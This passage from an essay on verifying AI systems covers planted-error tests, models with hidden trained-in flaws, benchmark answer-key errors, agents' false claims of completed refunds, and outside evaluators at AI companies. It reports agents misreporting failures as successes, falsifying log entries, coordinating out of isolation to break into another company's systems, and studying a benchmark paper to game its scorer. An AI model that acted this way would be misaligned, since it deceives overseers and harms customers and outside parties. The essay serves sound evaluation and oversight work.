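A tester can also plant errors and see whether an evaluator finds them, as researchers did when they sent customers wrong balances. The share of planted errors it finds helps estimate how many real ones it misses. If a reviewer catches 60% of planted errors and reports 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which the reviewer missed about 20. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

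Lavinda (2026), a chemist at Yeshiva University, tried this in *Known Good, Known Bad* with results from a student chemistry experiment. She gave the free version of ChatGPT one correct set of results and five sets with a planted error. She first asked it for a calculation and a brief evaluation, then told it that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line check.

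ChatGPT found three of the five errors at the first request and all five after the second. But the second request told it that something was wrong, and a user who relies on the system to find errors would not know to say that. With only five cases, even if they were a random sample of such errors, finding three is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Lavinda ran each case only once and judged the replies herself, knowing which error each contained.

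One of the missed errors gave the volume of an ingredient as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT accepted the figure, treated a different ingredient as the limiting one, and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. It also praised the purity of the product. After the second message, it identified the error but did not correct the yield, which should have been about 55.5%. A tester who records only whether an evaluator finds an error would miss the uncorrected yield.

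The correct set of results is also needed, because an evaluator that objects to everything would find every planted error. ChatGPT calculated the yield correctly for this set, but raised some unfounded doubts after being told about the teaching assistant. Estimating J would take many planted errors to measure sensitivity and many correct cases to measure specificity.

Lavinda also cites a much larger experiment by Omar and colleagues, who planted a false detail in patient descriptions and collected 5,400 replies from six models. Under ordinary instructions, the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 83% of replies.

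### Models with hidden flaws

Researchers can plant flaws in an AI model to test the people and tools that look for them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter users, some oppose AI regulation, and others are secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked directly.

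Sheshadri and colleagues then built an AI agent that investigates the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being investigated. The researchers could tell which tools worked because they knew what was wrong with each model, much as Olken knew how much material had gone into his test roads.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Flaws were easier to find in models that had learned them from invented documents than in models trained on examples of the flawed behaviour, and harder to find when the researchers had trained the model more thoroughly to conceal them. A detection rate for one kind of planted flaw therefore may not apply to another, or to flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training. The tests can still show that a tool is poor, since a tool that misses an easy planted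 flaw is unlikely to find a subtle real one.

### Errors in answer keys

Developers often compare AI models on benchmarks with a fixed answer key or automatic tests. People wrote these keys and tests and made mistakes in them, as they do when labelling samples.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model real software faults to fix and then runs tests on the result. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise a score without any improvement in skill. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer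 a useful measure of coding ability.

It makes sense to look for overly strict tests among the problems that models often fail. Overly lenient tests accept wrong solutions, so they are more likely to be attached to problems that models pass. An audit of failures alone will mostly lead to corrections that raise scores. To estimate the errors in both directions, auditors also have to check a random sample of the passes.

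Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult maths problems, and published a corrected version in June 2026. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest section from 50 problems to 43. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so anyone measuring progress has to test older models again on the corrected version.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and no model gives the same wrong answers. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 57%, and only about 7% of its answers marked wrong are actually right. A model that is right 95% of the time scores about 90%, and almost half of its answers marked wrong are actually right.

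## Checking deployed AI against records, outcomes and outside assessors

A benchmark has an answer key, even if the key contains mistakes. A company whose AI agent deals with real customers usually has no answer key, but it can check the agent's work against records. When an agent issues a refund, money moves between accounts, and someone can look up the transaction without asking the agent.

### Three levels of evidence for one refund

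Suppose a customer returns a pair of shoes, and an online shop's AI agent tells her that it has refunded £60 to her card. The agent's message is the weakest evidence of the refund, because a language model can write "your refund is on its way" whether or not it has done anything. The message is more useful to the shop if it reports a problem.

The log is better evidence because the shop's software records each request that the agent sends to other systems and each reply. If the log contains no refund request, the message was false. But a logged request doesn't prove that the refund went through, because the payment system might accept the request and reject it an hour later.

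The best evidence is the state of the accounts. The payment company's records show whether £60 left the shop's account, and the customer's bank can confirm whether it reached hers. Like an auditor who writes to a bank, the shop gets this evidence from organisations that had no part in the agent's work.

| Evidence | Who controls it | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
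| Agent's message | The agent | Failures that the agent admits | Failures that the agent overlooks or hides |
| Log of actions | The shop or its software supplier | A missing request, a wrong amount, a skipped check | A refund that fails later, entries that the agent has altered |
| Payment records | The payment company | A missing, duplicate or wrong refund | A skipped check, money that never arrives |
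| Bank account | The customer's bank | Money that never arrives | A skipped check |

All four can agree on a refund that the shop should not have made. To find out whether the customer was entitled to it, someone has to compare the refund with the shop's policy and the warehouse's record of returned shoes.

### How often agents' claims are false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares AI agents' claims with the resulting state of the database on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. After each run, a program checks the database against what it should contain. In one example, an agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it.

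Advani examined 9,876 runs by models from eight families and sorted the 1,730 failures by the agent's last message. In a "false success", the agent claimed to have completed an action. In an "honest failure", it admitted the problem or passed the customer to a person. The last three columns are shares of the failed runs.

| Type of task | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
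| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Most claims of success were still true. The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs, and about 7% of claims of success if every agent that succeeded said so. The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

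A program sorted the cases by looking for phrases such as "has been refunded", and a person who checked 200 of them agreed with it on 91.5%. The count of false successes may include agents that truthfully reported one action, such as a refund, but got another part of the task wrong.

In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which may explain why false claims were so rare. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one type of task worked this way and it produced only 15 false successes.

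On a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents use everyday apps and then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o. The figure excludes 3,120 runs that ended with no record, as well as two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished, because their reports could not distinguish success from failure.

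Advani also had five AI judges read the log and decide whether the agent had succeeded, and tried several sets of instructions for them. The best judge rated a false success from tau2-bench as more suspicious than a real one only 64% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Telling the judges exactly what the task required did not help. When an agent had failed, the judges usually rated failure as more likely if the agent admitted it than if it claimed success, so a company that relied on such a judge would reward agents for hiding their failures.

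A much simpler program that learned which words and phrases go with false successes did better, scoring 83% on tasks it had not seen. If staff could review only the most suspicious 10% of runs, this program would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, its score fell to about 69% when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The program is useful for deciding what to check first, but a shop that can look up a refund in the payment company's records doesn't need to guess from the wording whether it was made.

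Robots make similar mistakes. In the simulated tasks of *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that failed at least once misclassified some of its failures as successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 misclassified all of its failures this way.

Agents can also fail to detect that they have finished a task. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 simulated episodes but failed to report this in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents had to announce the end of a task with a set marker. They announced it too early in 1.6% of runs, but 22.7% of runs ended because the marker was missing. A refund agent that doesn't detect that it has already paid a customer might pay her again, which the payment records would show.

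### What only the log shows

An agent can reach the right final state even if it did the work wrongly. For example, if it refunds the correct amount without checking who is asking, the payment system still ends up as it should be. Cao and colleagues, whose work Advani cites, found that the agent broke the required procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. They relied partly on AI judges to find the violations, so the figures may include the judges' errors.

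In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), researchers removed tools that agents needed, which should have made the tasks impossible, but some agents still completed them. The researchers checked 100 of these cases by hand and found that in 91 of them the agent had answered without using any of the required tools, possibly because it had memorised the answer during training. Someone who looked only at the answers would have credited these agents with skills they hadn't used.

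A log is good evidence only if the agent can't change it. In an incident in July 2026, agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, although every case the investigators found was a small test. METR, which led the investigation, has since argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as their most important security systems. Comparing the log with the payment company's records would also expose a falsified refund, because the agent would have to alter both to hide it.

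### Why accurate records may not support a claim

If the shop checks every refund, it will have an accurate count of its agent's failures, and it might want to use that count to claim that its agent is better than a competitor's. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data collected for monitoring or to satisfy a regulator often can't support such a comparison, even if every figure is correct.

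The main example is self-driving cars. California required companies that tested these cars on public roads to report mileage and disengagements, when the car stops driving itself and a person takes over. A company with few disengagements may have a better car, or it may have chosen easier roads. The reports also left out simulations, private roads and some testing in other states.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, collects reports of crashes. These don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and several reports may describe the same crash. Companies also differ in how much they can find out about crashes, so a company with better data may report more crashes and look worse.

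The same problems affect refunds. These figures are invented:

| | Shop A | Shop B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported failures | 40 | 20 |
| Refunds handled | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Reported failures per 1,000 refunds | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Shop B has fewer failures, but shop A has a lower rate. If shop B checks every refund against the payment records, while shop A counts only the third of failures that customers report, then shop A's real rate is 1.2 per 1,000, and shop B does better. If shop B also handles more foreign cards, which cause more trouble, its lead is larger than the difference in rates. A count of failed payments doesn't measure whether either agent refunds the right people.

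Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before interpreting such data. It would state the claim being tested and how the measured outcome relates to it. It would also define the number of opportunities for failure, the conditions the claim covers, how the data came about and who has access to them. Deciding this early matters because a company can't count refunds it never recorded.

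A study of Waymo's driverless cars comes closer to a fair comparison. It compared the cars' crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. But only Waymo had the detailed mileage data, and its staff took part in the analysis. Lin and colleagues see this as a general problem, because the people with the best access to the evidence are often the least independent. They recommend open methods and, where possible, replication by outsiders.

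Even perfect data may be too scarce to settle a claim about rare events. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at 95% confidence, that it was safer. The same calculation applies to an auditor who samples sales and finds no errors.

The argument is sound, but Lin and colleagues don't measure how often people draw these mistaken conclusions, and nobody has yet tested their contract. A company could also misuse the argument to dismiss bad news. Forty missing refunds are a reason to look for a fault, however many refunds there were in total, and Lin and colleagues agree that such data are valuable for finding failures.

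### Later diagnoses in medicine

Hospitals face a harder version of the problem, because the outcome that would show whether an AI system was right may take years to appear. Suppose an AI system reads scans from 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. It flags 1,000 people, including 80 of those with cancer. Doctors do biopsies on everyone it flags, so they soon know about these 80. The other 20 cancers come to light only when the patients develop symptoms or have another scan. The hospital's estimate of the system's sensitivity therefore depends on when someone calculates it:

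| When the hospital calculates | Missed cancers known so far | Apparent sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the biopsies | 0 | 100% |
| After one year | 5 | 94% |
| After three years | 15 | 84% |
| When all the cancers are known | 20 | 80% |

After three years, the hospital may have replaced the system. Some patients will have gone to other hospitals, although a cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from a whole region, can help find them. Some cancers that appear later may not have existed at the time of the scan.

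The hospital could get an answer sooner by doing further tests on a random 900 of the 9,000 people the system did not flag. It would expect to find two cancers, which implies 20 in the whole group. But with only two cases, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 72, and the sensitivity from 53% to 97%. A larger sample would narrow the range but would mean more unnecessary tests on healthy people.

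Treatment can also change the outcome, as the support service did for people at risk of social withdrawal. If doctors give antibiotics as soon as a system warns of sepsis, a correct warning may later look like a false alarm.

In *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, the Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) proposes that hospitals manage AI systems as laboratories manage tests. A hospital would first define what a system is for and test it on its own patients, even if the supplier had already tested it elsewhere. It would then monitor the system throughout its use and make a named group responsible for investigating failures. ADLM argues that this responsibility is currently often split among computing departments, research groups and suppliers. It also wants outside bodies to run quality assessment schemes for AI, like those that send laboratories samples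 to test.

ADLM adds that AI systems need laboratory results that mean the same thing everywhere. A system that used the erroneous HbA1c results from England to predict diabetes would have overestimated the risk for many patients, even if its software had no faults.

The proposal is sensible, but it is a policy document and does not test whether these methods work for AI. Even for laboratories, there is little published evidence that outside schemes improve patients' care. ADLM's members would also gain influence from the proposal. An outside scheme could miss some faults, depending on its design. If the organiser sent the same image files to every hospital, it could find a hospital with the wrong software version or settings. To find a hospital whose scanner produced images that the system misread, it would have to test the system on that hospital's own patients.

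### What METR could see at OpenAI

An outside assessor of an AI company depends on the company for evidence. The investigation of the July 2026 incident is an unusually detailed example. In that incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

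The investigators had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI set the range of dates they could investigate. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

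The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196, some of which they already had. To test whether this set was complete, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, a method auditors call tracing. METR concluded that it had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

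There was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also produced 122 of the transcripts. METR found it hard to check the results by hand and expects that its search missed some of the falsified entries.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes this. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that trying not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

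In a separate exercise from July to August, METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not say what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this, so for now the evidence that the fixes work is OpenAI's own account.

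### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued for them that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, the model may already have caused harm inside the company, as in the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. Testing the model alone can't show, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every agent.

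Anthropic was the first to give such access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR had started work and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can remove narrowly defined information, and METR can publicly object without revealing what was removed.

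Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is also paying Accenture, already a business partner, to evaluate it.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

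- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics argue that this falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied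 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four assessors credible and their work valuable, but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

These limits matter because an assessor who can talk freely to staff may hear the kind of worries that, in Hubble's case, apparently never left the division that polished the mirror. An assessor who sees only the documents and people that the company selects is closer to the position of PIP's inspectors.

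### Illinois's audit law

All these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose their assessors. Illinois, however, will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York's law required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough to qualify.

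According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, developers must publish a redacted summary of each audit and give the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the safety framework it wrote. The law lists topics the framework must cover, including how the developer defines a catastrophic risk and protects its models from theft, but a developer could still write a lax framework and follow it perfectly. Lin and colleagues' argument applies here, since an accurate finding of compliance doesn't establish that the developer's models are safe.

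TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". An AI auditor cannot confirm that a safeguard is adequate in the way a financial auditor can confirm a balance in pounds with a bank. The same objection applies to much of AI assessment, because helpfulness and honesty have no agreed unit and two careful reviewers may score the same answer differently.

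### Recognised tests and field checks

Even an assessor with full access can get a misleading result if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The agents in the Hugging Face incident not only knew which benchmark they were taking but had used the published paper about it to work out how the scoring program would judge them. (They were partly wrong, because they expected a check that OpenAI had not switched on.)

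Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test cases. It behaves properly in a share g of the cases it recognises and a share h of those it doesn't. If it never mistakes real work for a test, its score is

r × g + (1 − r) × h

while its true rate at work is h, so the test overstates its performance by

r × (g − h)

If r is 50%, g is 99% and h is 90%, the score is 94.5%. Volkswagen's software recognised every laboratory test, so its r was effectively 100%. Test designers can reduce r by making tests more realistic, but they can't easily measure it, because asking the model whether it recognised a test relies on its own account.

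A field check avoids this problem by randomly selecting real refunds after the agent has dealt with them, so the agent has no test to recognise. A computer can compare every refund with the payment records, and staff need to examine only a sample to decide whether the customers were entitled to their money. The shop can also use blind samples, in which an employee buys shoes from an ordinary account, returns them and checks their own bank statement. The statement provides the evidence in the last row of the evidence table without using any customer's private data.

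Most field checks, however, involve private data. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, so it presumably can't review a random sample of real conversations, which would best show how the models behave at work. Rare errors also take many checks to rule out. To show at 95% confidence that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one refund in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 refunds and find no serious mistakes. If the supplier changes the model every month, reviewers can't simply add last month's checks to this month's.

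Some failures, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, are too dangerous to wait for, so assessors have to test for them before release, even if the model might recognise the test. For refunds, bookings and other routine work, a company can both test the model beforehand and check its results in use. A gap between the test score and those results is a warning that the model may have recognised the test, or that the test cases may have been easier than customers' real requests. Staff can't tell which by rerunning the old test, but they can by adding some of the real requests to it.
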